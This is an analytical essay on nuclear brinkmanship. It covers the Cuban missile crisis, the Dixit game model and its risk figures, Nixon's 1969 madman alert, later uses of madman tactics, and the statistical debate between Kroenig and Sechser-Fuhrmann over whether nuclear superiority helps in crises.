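Both leaders wanted to keep the danger manageable but had trouble doing so. Kennedy's civilian advisers asked the navy to place its blockade close to Cuba, so that Soviet captains would have more time to think, and to cripple rather than sink any ship that defied it. Defense Secretary McNamara gave explicit instructions. The navy let harmless cargo through, but Dixit and colleagues, relying on the political scientist Graham Allison's 1971 history, report that it mostly followed its standard procedures.

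The air force acted more dangerously. Without telling Kennedy, its chief, General Curtis LeMay, sent nuclear bombers past their usual turnaround points so that Soviet radar would detect them. An American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Moscow reacted calmly both times, but neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had chosen to take those risks.

The Soviet Presidium twice prepared orders that would have let its commander in Cuba use short-range nuclear weapons against an American invasion, but cancelled both before sending them. But it could not control everyone on the island. Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to fire on American planes on October 27 and refused the Soviet ambassador's request to withdraw the order. The same day, a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba because a local commander had interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow intended.

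In the most alarming incident, the crew of a Soviet submarine near the blockade line considered firing a nuclear torpedo when American ships challenged them. In the best-known version, which a crew member told at a conference in Havana in 2002, three officers had to agree to fire and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

Dixit and colleagues also retell a later account by the historian Serhii Plokhy, in which the outcome depended even more on chance. The submarine, where temperatures exceeded 50 degrees Celsius, had surfaced at night among American ships. Aircraft dropped flares to get better photographs, and the captain thought he was under attack. He ordered a dive and told his crew to prepare the torpedo. The signal officer had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight, and Arkhipov, who was behind him, was still outside. He saw an American destroyer signalling an apology for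 the planes, so he went below and told the captain, who cancelled the order.

The Americans did not know that the torpedo was nuclear, so it added to the risk of war without adding to anyone's leverage. Much of the danger on that last weekend was similar. Dixit and colleagues think the top leaders realized very late how far they had lost control. Nalebuff's reassuring result, that a steeper crisis ends sooner, depends on leaders being able to see how steep the crisis is.

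### The crisis as a game of thirteen steps

Dixit and colleagues turned this history into a game of Chicken that the two sides play once a day from October 16 to October 28. In each round, each side either concedes or defies. If only one side concedes, it loses *L* = 1 and the other gets *W* = 1. If both concede, both get 0. If both defy, disaster happens with a probability set for that day. If there is no disaster, they play again the next day.

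Each side knows how bad a disaster would be for it, a number *C*, but doesn't know the other side's *C*. In the model, each *C* is a random number equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. A side with *C* below 1 would rather have the disaster than concede, so 10 percent of possible governments never give in.

Each day has a threshold, and a side concedes if its cost, *C*, is above it, so the sides with the highest costs concede first. Dixit and colleagues found the thresholds by working backwards from the last day, when disaster is certain if neither side concedes. If *q* is the chance that the opponent concedes that day, then conceding is better than defying when *C* is greater than 1 + *q*/(1 − *q*). In the solution *q* is 16 percent, which makes the threshold 1.19. Each earlier threshold is the cost at which a side is indifferent between conceding that day and conceding the next.

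| Date | Assumed risk of disaster if neither side concedes that day | A side concedes if its cost of disaster is above | Chance of disaster that day, if the crisis gets that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 16 | 1% | 9.9 | 1% |
| October 19 | 5% | 6.9 | 4% |
| October 22 | 10% | 4.3 | 7% |
| October 24 | 20% | 2.9 | 13% |
| October 26 | 50% | 1.8 | 30% |
| October 27 | 75% | 1.4 | 46% |
| October 28 | 100% | 1.2 | 71% |

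The last column is lower than the assumed risk because either side may concede in time. On Saturday, October 27, each side has a 21 percent chance of conceding, so the chance that both defy is 62 percent. Multiplying that by the assumed risk of three-quarters gives 46 percent, which Dixit and colleagues report as nearly 50 percent. This figure applies only if the crisis has already lasted eleven days without a concession or a disaster. In the model, two randomly chosen governments would get that far about once in 190 tries.

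Dixit and colleagues also report a cumulative risk of nearly 60 percent over the whole crisis, and an earlier abstract of theirs puts it "as high as 60%". This is meant to be the chance of disaster as of October 16, before anyone knows how tough the two sides are, but it does not follow from their own thresholds. Both sides will still be defying each other after October 22 only if both have a cost below 4.3, and the chance of that is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 19 percent. Most crises in the model therefore end within a week, while the daily risks are still small.

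Multiplying out all thirteen days gives a total risk of about 16 percent. The published total appears to multiply each day's danger by the chance of getting through the day before, instead of the chance of getting through every earlier day. The same inputs give very different answers to different questions:

| Question | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| At any time in the crisis, as of October 16 | 16% (published as nearly 60%) |
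| From October 24 onward, if neither side has conceded by then | 35% |
| On October 27, if the crisis gets that far | 46% |
| By the end of October 27, if both sides defy each other every day until then | 96% |

### How far to trust the inputs

Dixit and colleagues call their inputs informed guesses. They started with a low risk, used Kennedy's own estimates for the middle of the crisis, and raised the numbers sharply for the last days because of the loss of control. The two governments did defy each other through October 27, which on these figures gave them a 96 percent chance of disaster, as the table shows. They may have avoided it by luck, but more likely the real daily risks were lower.

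Dixit and colleagues infer that both sides must have been very tough to last so long, or must have underestimated the danger until the final weekend. The second explanation is plausible and fits the history of the submarine and the U-2s. But it only explains why the two sides held out, and their survival is still just as surprising if the danger really was that large.

The results also depend on *C*, the assumed harm from disaster. Powell's formula gives a side with *C* = 10 a resolve of 2/11, or 18 percent. This means that even the most cautious government in the model would accept an 18 percent chance of nuclear war in order to win. A typical one, with *C* = 5, would accept 33 percent. Powell's example used a typical resolve of 10 percent and produced a risk of 1.5 percent. Dixit and colleagues tried maximum values of *C* from 5 to 20 and found broadly similar results. All of those values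 make nuclear war less than a hundred times as bad as losing the argument over Cuba, and many people would consider even a hundred times a low estimate.

People who took part in the crisis disagreed by a similar margin. On October 24, the day the blockade took effect, Kennedy thought the chance of war was 20 percent. Kennedy later put it between one in three and one in two, as the engineer Martin Hellman recounts. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a junior member of one of the working groups. He and his immediate superiors put the chance between one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

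Ellsberg's group reasoned that the United States had such an advantage in nuclear weapons that any sane Soviet leader would have to back down. The group was predicting Khrushchev's choice and didn't account for what the submarine captain, the missile crew or General LeMay might do. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates had been right. Those estimates still depend on a few people's opinions about an event that didn't happen.

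Kennedy's estimates look close to the model's 35 percent from October 24 onward, but they don't independently support it, because Dixit and colleagues used them to choose the inputs. They also treated his 20 percent as the risk for a single day of mutual defiance. Kennedy may well have meant the chance that the whole crisis would end in war, in which case the model's daily risks are too high from that point on.

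The absence of a nuclear war doesn't show how high the risk was either. Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet* quotes Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy, as crediting the outcome to "plain dumb luck". Hellman compares the record of nuclear peace to a run of coin tosses that all landed the safe way up. We can learn something from the run itself, but more from how close each toss came to landing the other way, and in 1962 it came very close. The near misses are good evidence that an estimate of 1 percent or less is too low, but they don't show whether 5 percent or 40 percent is closer to the true risk.

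### Does Chicken fit the case?

Some game theorists reject this account of the crisis. Frank Zagare (2014) surveyed the main game-theoretic explanations and judged that Schelling's contradicts the accepted history. The political scientist Steven Brams wrote in Plus Magazine that the crisis only looks like Chicken, and that a different game better represents what the American and Soviet leaders wanted.

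The timing of the Soviet decisions partly supports the doubters. The Presidium had ruled out war before the blockade began, and within three days it was ready to accept roughly the deal that ended the crisis. Most of the danger came after that. The rising risk may have hurried Khrushchev and stopped him from holding out for more, but it is hard to show that the risk changed his mind about keeping the missiles. The threat of an American attack on Cuba would also have given him a reason to settle, even without any danger of events getting out of control.

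The settlement doesn't match the payoffs in the model either. Each day of the game ends with a winner and a loser, with both sides conceding, or with both defying. But in 1962 Khrushchev gave up the missiles in Cuba and got a promise not to invade, along with the secret removal of the missiles in Turkey. That was better for him than submitting with nothing in return and worse for Kennedy than an outright win. Powell's formula shows why such a compromise helps end a crisis. If a concession lowers the loss for submitting from 1 to 0, the resolve of the state with *w* = 1 and *d* = 19 falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, so it has less reason to hold out.

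The deal still depended on assuring Khrushchev that the United States would not attack if he removed the missiles, and Kennedy could only partly provide that assurance. If Khrushchev had believed that Kennedy could not restrain his generals, he would have had no reason to take the missiles home. The military chiefs distrusted Khrushchev's announcement and wanted to go ahead with the air strike. LeMay told the president that the United States had lost and "ought to just go in there today". The two governments did not complete their agreement until November 20.

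## The madman theory and Nixon's secret alert of 1969

The madman theory is the idea that a leader gains leverage by seeming irrational enough to carry out a ruinous threat. This gets around the credibility problem, because an opponent who thinks a leader may be insane can't count on him to back down. Richard Nixon tried to create that impression in 1969. During the Cuban crisis seven years earlier, Kennedy had needed to convince Khrushchev that the American side was under his control.

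Schelling's solution differs from the madman theory because his boat-rocker creates a real danger, and can do so while everyone agrees that he is sane. The madman only tries to convince the other passenger that he is crazy, so if he is pretending, the boat is as safe as before.

In the earlier example, a risk of about 1 percent was enough to make an ordinary challenger comply. A suspicion that the leader making the threat is mad could have the same effect. A challenger who sees a 2 percent chance that the leader will attack should comply, even if the leader is sane and the true chance is zero. A sane leader who pretends to be mad therefore gets the benefit of a risk without running it. But any sane leader might try this, so opponents have a reason to doubt the threat.

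### From Ellsberg's lectures to Nixon

Daniel Ellsberg gave a lecture titled "The Political Uses of Madness" in Boston in March 1959. The political scientist Roseanne McManus (2019) describes it in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* as the first and most complete statement of the theory. Ellsberg imagined a "blackmailer" who makes a demand and threatens a war that would be terrible for both sides. He argued that the blackmailer is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad", and he saw two ways to appear convincingly mad.

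A blackmailer can appear mad in two ways. One is to seem unpredictable, so that the victim thinks the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". The other is to seem consistent and calculating but have strange preferences, such as indifference to the costs of war or unwillingness to accept anything short of total victory.

In Powell's formula, a leader who seems to have unusual preferences can change the opponent's estimate of his resolve. A state with *w* = 1, *s* = 1 and *d* = 19 has a resolve of 10 percent, whatever its opponent believes. If the opponent believes that the state's leader hardly minds war, so that *d* is only 3, it will estimate his resolve at 50 percent. If *d* seems to be 1, the leader appears to find war no worse than submission, and his threat is fully credible.

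Other strategists worked on the same puzzle. Schelling wrote that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities" in some conflicts. Herman Kahn, an analyst at RAND, wrote of the "rationality of irrationality" and described a driver in a game of Chicken who arrives drunk, puts on very dark glasses and throws his steering wheel out of the window. The idea is much older. Machiavelli wrote in 1517 that it can be wise "to simulate madness". History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?* cites a Hittite king who, three thousand years before Machiavelli, threatened a hostage-taker with destruction "along with your land".

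According to the same essay, none of the strategists of the late 1950s recommended the tactic. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant his lecture as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave.

Nixon's version comes from a 1978 memoir by his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Haldeman recalled that during the 1968 campaign, Nixon said he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to stop the war. His aides would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that "we can't restrain him when he is angry", and that he had his hand on the nuclear button. Nixon predicted that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would be in Paris within two days, "begging for peace".

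Ellsberg doubts that Nixon got the idea from him. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2023) suggest that Nixon learned it as Eisenhower's vice president. Eisenhower believed that a nuclear warning to China, sent through the Indian prime minister, had played a decisive part in ending the Korean War. When the State Department looked into the claim in 1965, it found no record of such a specific warning. In his notes, Dulles recorded only that he had told the prime minister to expect a "stronger" military effort if the talks failed.

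Other evidence supports Haldeman's story. A White House paper of March 1969 proposed making the Soviets worry that "we are losing our patience and may get out of control". In 1972 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told a Pentagon official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'".

### The road to the alert

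Nixon and Kissinger began with a smaller bluff. In the spring and summer of 1969, the navy practised laying mines in the Philippines so that Hanoi would think the navy was about to close the port of Haiphong. Hanoi did not respond, but two Senate investigators noticed that the navy had shipped 1,000 mines to the base at Subic Bay and asked why.

In July Nixon warned Hanoi through Jean Sainteny, a French intermediary, that if the Paris talks had produced no solution by November 1, he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force". The navy drew up a plan, code-named Duck Hook, to mine Haiphong, and Kissinger's staff added bombing. A September draft included two nuclear options, one against three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos and the other against two railways to China. Anthony Lake, one of Kissinger's aides, asked what the United States would do if these actions failed.

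Defense Secretary Melvin Laird criticized a related plan by the military chiefs, warning that the United States might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days without a decisive result. Nixon also worried about the antiwar demonstrations planned for October 15 and mid-November. He called off the planned attack and ordered a secret nuclear alert instead.

### What the alert consisted of

On October 9 the White House asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a plan to show Moscow that the United States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November". The operation was officially a readiness test. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told commanders that their actions should be "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening, and he left the formal alert level unchanged.

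The operation ran from October 13 to October 30. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, cancelled its normal flights to keep more aircraft on the ground, ready for take-off. It resumed flying on October 18 and stopped again on October 25. For the last four days, in a mission called Giant Lance, nuclear-armed B-52s flew on airborne alert, on routes the Pentagon had planned over the Arctic. The land-based missiles played no part because they were always on high alert, so their readiness could not be visibly raised.

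The navy moved aircraft carriers and missile submarines and followed Soviet merchant ships heading for Haiphong. The destroyer *Orleck* intercepted one of them, the *Svirsk*, on October 20 and launched a small drone to photograph the Soviet crew.

Moscow was supposed to notice all this, connect it with Vietnam, conclude that Nixon might be losing his self-control, and pressure Hanoi. Each step was doubtful. Moving bombers on an orderly schedule shows that a government is prepared, but is weak evidence that its leader is unstable. The alert also had to frighten the Soviet leadership without the American public or the NATO allies finding out. Krepon (2015), in *Nuclear Weapons and Nixon's Madman Theory*, judges that it was impossible to scare one audience enough without scaring the others.

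### What Moscow made of it

The CIA reported on October 27 that it had seen no sign of "acute concern" among the Soviets and no mention of the alert in their press or diplomacy. It also listed some military movements that might have been responses, including Soviet ships that reversed course in the Red Sea on October 21, but most of that list is still secret.

Later accounts disagree about how much the Soviets understood. Krepon writes that they noticed what Nixon was doing and reacted quietly. Nixon met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, during the alert. Dobrynin, who had been through the Cuban missile crisis, took the mixed messages for a bluff. The National Security Archive, however, has found no mention of the alert in the memoirs of Dobrynin or the Soviet foreign minister, and does not know whether Moscow ever connected it with Vietnam. Without the Soviet records, we can't tell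 whether the signal failed because the Soviets didn't understand it or because they didn't believe it.

Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, concluded that the operation was both dangerous and ineffective and "produced the worst of all worlds". One danger came from High Heels, an annual war game scheduled for the same weeks, in which commanders practised sending orders to use nuclear weapons. The Soviets might have intercepted a practice order while watching real bombers go on alert, and a Defense Intelligence Agency official warned that this "could cause a hazardous situation". The extra radio traffic could also have delayed genuine messages about Soviet reactions. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird limited the war game to officials in Washington.

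Secrecy made the alert more dangerous because the commanders did not know its purpose, so they had little basis for predicting Soviet reactions or deciding how to respond. If Moscow never understood the message, the armed bombers created risk without giving anyone leverage, as the Soviet submarine's torpedo had in 1962.

November 1 passed, and Nixon did not carry out his threat. The alert had changed neither Soviet policy nor Hanoi's position in Paris. Nixon and Kissinger turned to a slower strategy, withdrawing American troops while building up the South Vietnamese army. They bombed and mined the North heavily in 1972 and signed an agreement in January 1973, and South Vietnam fell in April 1975. Nixon had wanted to seem beyond restraint, but he held back in 1969 for rational reasons, including fear of how protesters at home would react.

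### Was it about Vietnam at all?

In *Nixon's Nuclear Specter* (2015), the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball argue that the alert was meant to make Moscow put pressure on Hanoi. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record found "no definitive explanation." They raised a second possibility, that Nixon ordered the alert to deter a Soviet strike on China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union and China were in a border dispute, and American intelligence had reports that Soviet leaders were considering such a strike.

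Kissinger's memoirs give the second reading a little support. He wrote that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against those facilities, but did not mention the alert by name. Even Wheeler, who had run the operation, wrote to Laird on November 6 that its success was hard to measure because its objectives were "unknown".

The evidence that Vietnam was the motive is stronger. The planning order named November 1, the date in Nixon's warning to Hanoi, and that date had no obvious connection with the Chinese border. The White House also kept the reports on Soviet reactions in its Vietnam files. Nixon could have had both aims, but that would have made the signal even harder to interpret. A Soviet officer who saw American bombers go on alert in October 1969 had good reason to think first of China.

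### Do leaders with a reputation for madness do better?

One failure under one president is weak evidence about the theory in general. In *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus (2020) looked for a wider pattern. She measured each leader's reputation for madness by how often news sources used words for madness about them, then compared these reputations with outcomes in 62,384 yearly pairings of leaders and in 759 military disputes, which range from threats to open fighting.

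Her clearest result concerns deterrence. Other states were more likely to start disputes with leaders who had a strong reputation for madness than with leaders who had none. The effect of a strong reputation was about five times that of a slight one (0.90 compared with 0.17 in her statistical model), and this effect persisted when she changed her measures and samples.

She also looked at disputes that the supposed madman started. Targets responded with military action of their own in 42 percent of all the disputes, and they were more likely to do so against a leader with a strong reputation for madness. This finding is shakier, because such a leader started only about 14 of the 759 disputes and the effect almost disappears when she averages reputations over five years.

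Targets were less likely to resist a leader with a slight reputation for madness if the leader's country held less than about 40 percent of the two sides' combined military strength. This result, from a correction McManus published after finding a coding error, means that such a reputation mainly helps weak states. A US president is not in that position against most opponents.

A reputation for madness may not be the cause of all these effects. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influenced the result on deterrence, and other governments had reasons to confront him that were unrelated to his sanity. McManus controlled for the number of disputes each leader had recently started, but controls cannot fully separate a reputation for madness from the behaviour that earned it.

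Experiments get around this problem by randomly varying how a leader is described to participants. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments and found that seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages against foreign adversaries, which supports the theory more than most earlier work does. He also found that it hurt the leader substantially at home. Voters want a competent leader and tend to disapprove of one who seems crazy, and foreign governments may then doubt that he has the support to carry out his threats. This may be why Nixon hid his attempt from the American public. However, survey respondents aren't responsible for defending a country, and they can't watch a leader for months as Dobrynin watched Nixon.

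### The madman's promise

A leader who seems mad may make believable threats, but his targets won't believe his promise to stop if they comply. If he seems just as likely to attack whether or not they comply, he has no leverage, however frightening he is. If giving in would also leave them weaker, complying may look more dangerous than defying him.

This could explain why a slight reputation for madness does better than a strong one. A little madness makes a leader riskier to defy, but too much makes it risky to deal with him at all. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a summary of research using surveys and experiments, describes the same trade-off, in which perceived madness makes threats more credible but commitments to peace less credible. In the disputes McManus studied, a reputation for madness did more harm the stronger the leader's country was relative to its opponent. She takes this as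 a sign that mistrust is the cause, because a strong madman is better able to make further demands later.

She therefore argues that the type of madness matters. In her 2019 article, she classified madness by whether the leader seems to weigh consequences and by how far the madness extends, and she gave one case for each combination.

| How opponents saw the leader | Mad about particular issues | Mad about everything |
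|---|---|---|
| **Calculates, but has extreme preferences** | Hitler over the Sudetenland in 1938, at first | Saddam Hussein |
| **Does not weigh consequences** | Khrushchev over Berlin | Muammar al-Qaddafi |

McManus expects the top left cell to work best. In 1938 Hitler appeared to care fanatically about uniting Germans in one state and to be ready to fight for it. Britain and France could believe both that he would carry out his threat and that the German-speaking Sudetenland would satisfy him. After he occupied Prague the following March, few people thought his demands had a limit. McManus cautions that many other things affected these four cases, so they make her theory plausible but don't prove it.

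The tactic is thus most likely to work when the leader seems fanatical about one demand that the opponent can meet and reasonable about everything else. But the image Nixon told Haldeman he wanted, of an angry man whose aides can't restrain him, belongs closer to the bottom row.

### Trump, Putin and unpredictability

Donald Trump has embraced the tactic more openly than Nixon did. In 2017, during talks on a trade agreement with South Korea, he reportedly told his negotiator to say that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". As in Nixon's plan, an aide was to deliver the warning. In 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the administration's changing tariff threats "strategic uncertainty".

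In response to the tariffs, the European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower their own trade barriers, and Britain made limited concessions. But Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* notes that Trump paused the tariffs for 90 days after business and the public reacted badly, before he had struck any deal. In May 2025 he cut the rate on Chinese goods from 145 percent to 30 percent without a specific concession in return. This fits Schwartz's finding about the strategy's domestic drawbacks. It doesn't show how much of Trump's leverage came from seeming mad, because access to the American market gives even a calm president considerable leverage.

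Talmadge and Seitz (2025), in *Why Trump's madman act doesn't work*, compare the madman to a drunk driver in a small car who frightens the driver of a larger one. They conclude that leaders who have tried this tactic have mostly failed. Seitz, in the Cato Institute's *Do Madman Tactics Work?*, attributes the failures to problems of signalling, credibility and reassurance. All three problems were present in 1969. The alert was hard to interpret, Dobrynin thought Nixon was a bluffer, and nothing in the plan assured Moscow that helping would end the pressure.

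Trump made his most extreme threat in April 2026, six weeks into the war with Iran, when he posted that "a whole civilization will die tonight" (Kluth, 2026, *The Iran war is all about psychology*). A two-week ceasefire followed. A supporter could count this as a success, but Washington Monthly (2026) replied that the main gain was reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open before the bombing began. Both views are commentary, and the order of events can't show that the threat caused the ceasefire, because Iran had been under attack for weeks and had other reasons to want a pause.

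Opinion on the madman theory has since been divided. Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Politics of Uncertainty* (2026) holds that unpredictability has often given Trump an advantage in negotiations but now unsettles allies too. In *Trump’s erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Latham thinks that the conditions that once favoured the tactic have gone and that volatility without clear aims or visible limits no longer works. He makes an exception for limited ambiguity, such as Washington's refusal to say whether it would defend Taiwan.

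Writers also apply the label to Vladimir Putin. Catoggio, in *Mad Men*, a commentary in The Dispatch, calls Russia's repeated hints about using nuclear weapons in Ukraine "the madman theory at work". The hints alone don't establish that, because a calculating leader could also make them, either to remind NATO that the war might escalate by accident, which would be Schelling's kind of threat, or because he cares more about Ukraine than NATO does. To know whether Putin gained anything by seeming mad, we would need evidence that Western governments doubted his sanity and held back because of it.

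## How often nuclear threats have changed an opponent's behaviour

Kennedy's success over Cuba and Nixon's failure in 1969 are only two cases, and historians dispute the reasons for both outcomes. Political scientists have compared larger numbers of crises to find out whether manipulating nuclear risk works, first through detailed histories and later with statistics. In January 2013 one journal published two statistical studies that seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

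### What presidents thought they were doing

In *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987), the political scientist Richard Betts used declassified documents to compare the standard logic of deterrence with the decisions of leaders who considered nuclear threats. He covered eleven confrontations, from the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 to President Carter's warning in 1980 that the United States would fight to keep outside powers from controlling the Persian Gulf. He classed six as lower-risk and five, including the Cuban missile crisis and two crises over Berlin, as higher-risk. The United States made most of the threats, and most were vague.

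Betts suggests that the presidents who made these threats were neither consciously bluffing nor prepared to face the consequences if the threats failed. They had mostly put off deciding what they would do. That keeps an opponent guessing, but it is not what Schelling meant by a threat that leaves something to chance.

Betts also called the years of American nuclear superiority a mythical "golden age", and the Berlin blockade supports his doubts. In 1948 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it sent B-29s, the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, to bases in Britain. The Soviet Union still kept the roads to West Berlin closed for nearly a year, so the bombers failed if they were meant to reopen them. They may have deterred Soviet forces from shooting down the planes that supplied the city, though Moscow had other reasons to avoid a war.

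### Two studies, two answers

Kroenig argued in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that a larger arsenal helps even when both sides have a secure second strike. A state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept more risk, as a state with a missile defence can in Powell's model.

A reviewer of Kroenig's later book, writing for NDU Press (2018), doubted that any leader would consider a dispute worth 50 million deaths but not 70 million. The theory doesn't require leaders to think this way, because in a crisis they accept a risk of those deaths, not the deaths themselves. But the reviewer also called such casualty estimates wildly uncertain, and a leader who can't trust the estimates has little reason to run more risk because of them.

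Kroenig tested the theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 2001, mostly using outcomes from the International Crisis Behavior dataset. A state won if it achieved its basic goals, while a compromise, stalemate or defeat counted as failure. He divided the crises into 26 pairs of opponents and entered each pair once from each side, which gave 52 observations. The side with more nuclear weapons won 14 of the 26 pairings (about 54 percent), and the side with fewer won 4 (about 15 percent).

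In the same issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann studied more than 200 compellent threats made by states with and without nuclear weapons. They counted a threat as successful only if the target gave in to it. American threats against Panama in 1989, Iraq in 1990–91 and Serbia in 1999 therefore count as failures, although the United States won the wars that followed. Nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states more than 30 percent. Having more nuclear weapons than the target made no difference.

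| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states | More than 200 compellent threats |
| **Comparison** | The larger arsenal and the smaller one | States with nuclear weapons and states without |
| **Success** | A state achieves its basic goals, which may be to keep what it has | The target gives in to a demand for change |
| **Success rates** | 54% and 15% | 20% and over 30% |

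Sechser and Fuhrmann explain their result by arguing that coercive nuclear threats lack credibility. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory because they may ruin it, so the coercer has to threaten punishment instead. Carrying out that threat would bring sanctions, isolation and perhaps military intervention on the coercer. It is hard to believe that a state would accept these consequences for something it has so far lived without. Pakistan, for example, badly wants the Indian part of Kashmir but has survived for decades without it.

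Kroenig objected that this argument stops at the credibility problem, although theorists have worked on ways around it since 1960. He is right that a state can still use brinkmanship when its threat to attack deliberately isn't believable. But if brinkmanship regularly solved the problem, nuclear states should have a better record at compellence than they do.

### Twenty crises are very few

In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) objected that Kroenig had counted each event twice in his data, since an American victory in the Cuban missile crisis is also a Soviet defeat. Kroenig (2013) replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* that this is standard practice, because both sides in a crisis can win or both can lose.

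Statistical methods can allow for the doubling if the data correctly identify which entries belong together. *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013) found that Kroenig's data did not, because a faulty variable had sorted the 26 pairs into only 17 groups. This error made the result look more certain than it was. By the published calculation, a relationship this strong would appear by chance about 0.3 percent of the time if arsenal size had no effect. Correcting the groups raised that figure to 4 percent, and a method better suited to small samples raised it to 7 percent, just above the usual 5 percent cut-off.

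A change from 4 to 7 percent doesn't refute the result, but the result also depends on a few debatable entries. France is listed as a nuclear power in the Berlin crisis of 1961, with an arsenal of zero. The Congo in 1964 is counted as a United States victory over the Soviet Union, but the United States helped fly in Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages, made no demand of Moscow and received no concession. The 1999 entry for India and Pakistan is debatable because nobody outside the two countries knew which had more usable weapons.

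The way Kroenig counted allies is a more serious problem. The Soviet Union prevailed in Berlin in 1961 although the United States had far more nuclear weapons, which should count against his claim that nuclear superiority helps states win crises. But he also compared the Soviet arsenal separately with those of Britain and France, so the same crisis added four entries that supported his claim. When Sechser and Fuhrmann added the American arsenal to those of its allies, the effect of superiority disappeared.

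Kroenig replied that it would be absurd to give Britain credit for American bombs in the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France had invaded Egypt without telling Washington, and Eisenhower pressed them to withdraw while Khrushchev made nuclear threats against London and Paris. Kroenig also reported that his result held when he left out states with a nuclear-armed protector. Higgins and colleagues found that, once they had corrected the errors, the result did not hold when they left out Britain and France.

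A simple count avoids some of these difficulties. Sechser and Fuhrmann published the original dataset's winners for the same 20 crises. The side with more nuclear weapons won alone in eight, the side with fewer won alone in two, both sides won in two, and nobody won in the other eight. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared superiority to a coin flip because the stronger side won in only 10 of the 20, but they should have compared that with the weaker side's four wins. Even so, a split of eight to two is weak evidence, because a fair coin tossed ten times gives a result at least that lopsided about one time in nine.

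Kroenig's later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, estimates that states with nuclear superiority are over ten times more likely to achieve their goals in a crisis. In the raw figures, they were three and a half times as likely. With so few crises, the adjustments behind the larger number can't be very reliable. Higgins and colleagues found that a secure second-strike capability predicted victory more consistently than superiority did, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions from the same small dataset.

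### Why a success rate can mislead

The larger study has its own weaknesses. Kroenig (2013) pointed out that a show of force by the threatener was almost the only thing in it that predicted success. In some versions of the analysis, weaker states did better than stronger ones. He took this as a sign that the dataset was faulty. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that earlier research had also found no clear advantage for powerful states, partly because leaders of weak states gain at home and abroad from standing up to them. They added that researchers should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether the results are surprising.

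A later post on Duck of Minerva, the blog that hosted the exchange, argued that this defence has an overlooked implication. If power doesn't show up in success rates, any benefit from nuclear weapons might not either, because a stronger state can ask for more.

Suppose a state can demand any amount *x*, and the chance that the target agrees is 1 − *x*/10. The state's average gain, *x*(1 − *x*/10), is largest when it demands 5, and the target then agrees half the time. If nuclear weapons make the target more willing to agree, so that the chance rises to 1 − *x*/20, the state does best by demanding 10. The target still agrees half the time, so the weapons double the state's average gain without changing its success rate.

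Selection into crises causes a similar problem. A target that would yield to a nuclear state may do so quietly or avoid provoking it, so public threats may go mainly to stubborn targets. Kroenig's set of crises also excludes challenges that a rival considered but dropped. He adjusted for selection statistically, but any such adjustment depends on assumptions about crises that never happened. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* approaches the problem by examining how the balance of forces affects who starts crises, and its results also weaken the case for superiority.

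### How the two results can both hold

The studies disagree mostly because they define success differently. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, China held military exercises to discourage Taiwan from moving towards independence, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier and other ships. China did not attack, and Kroenig counts that as an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that if American nuclear weapons contributed at all, they did so by deterring China, so the case is not evidence about compellence.

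Kroenig finds that states with larger nuclear arsenals win more often, while Sechser and Fuhrmann find that they have no advantage in compellence. These findings could both be right if larger arsenals help states defend the status quo but not change it. Kroenig doubts that anyone can cleanly separate deterrence from compellence. In the Cuban missile crisis, American pressure was compellence if the status quo included the Soviet missiles and deterrence if it did not. He therefore prefers to study all serious confrontations between nuclear powers.

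Neither approach shows that nuclear danger caused the result. A contributor to Good Authority observed that the variables in such studies are many steps removed from the outcome and affect several governments at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Case studies can give better evidence of what leaders were thinking, and Kroenig's later book, discussed in an H-Diplo | ISSF roundtable, includes them alongside its statistical model.

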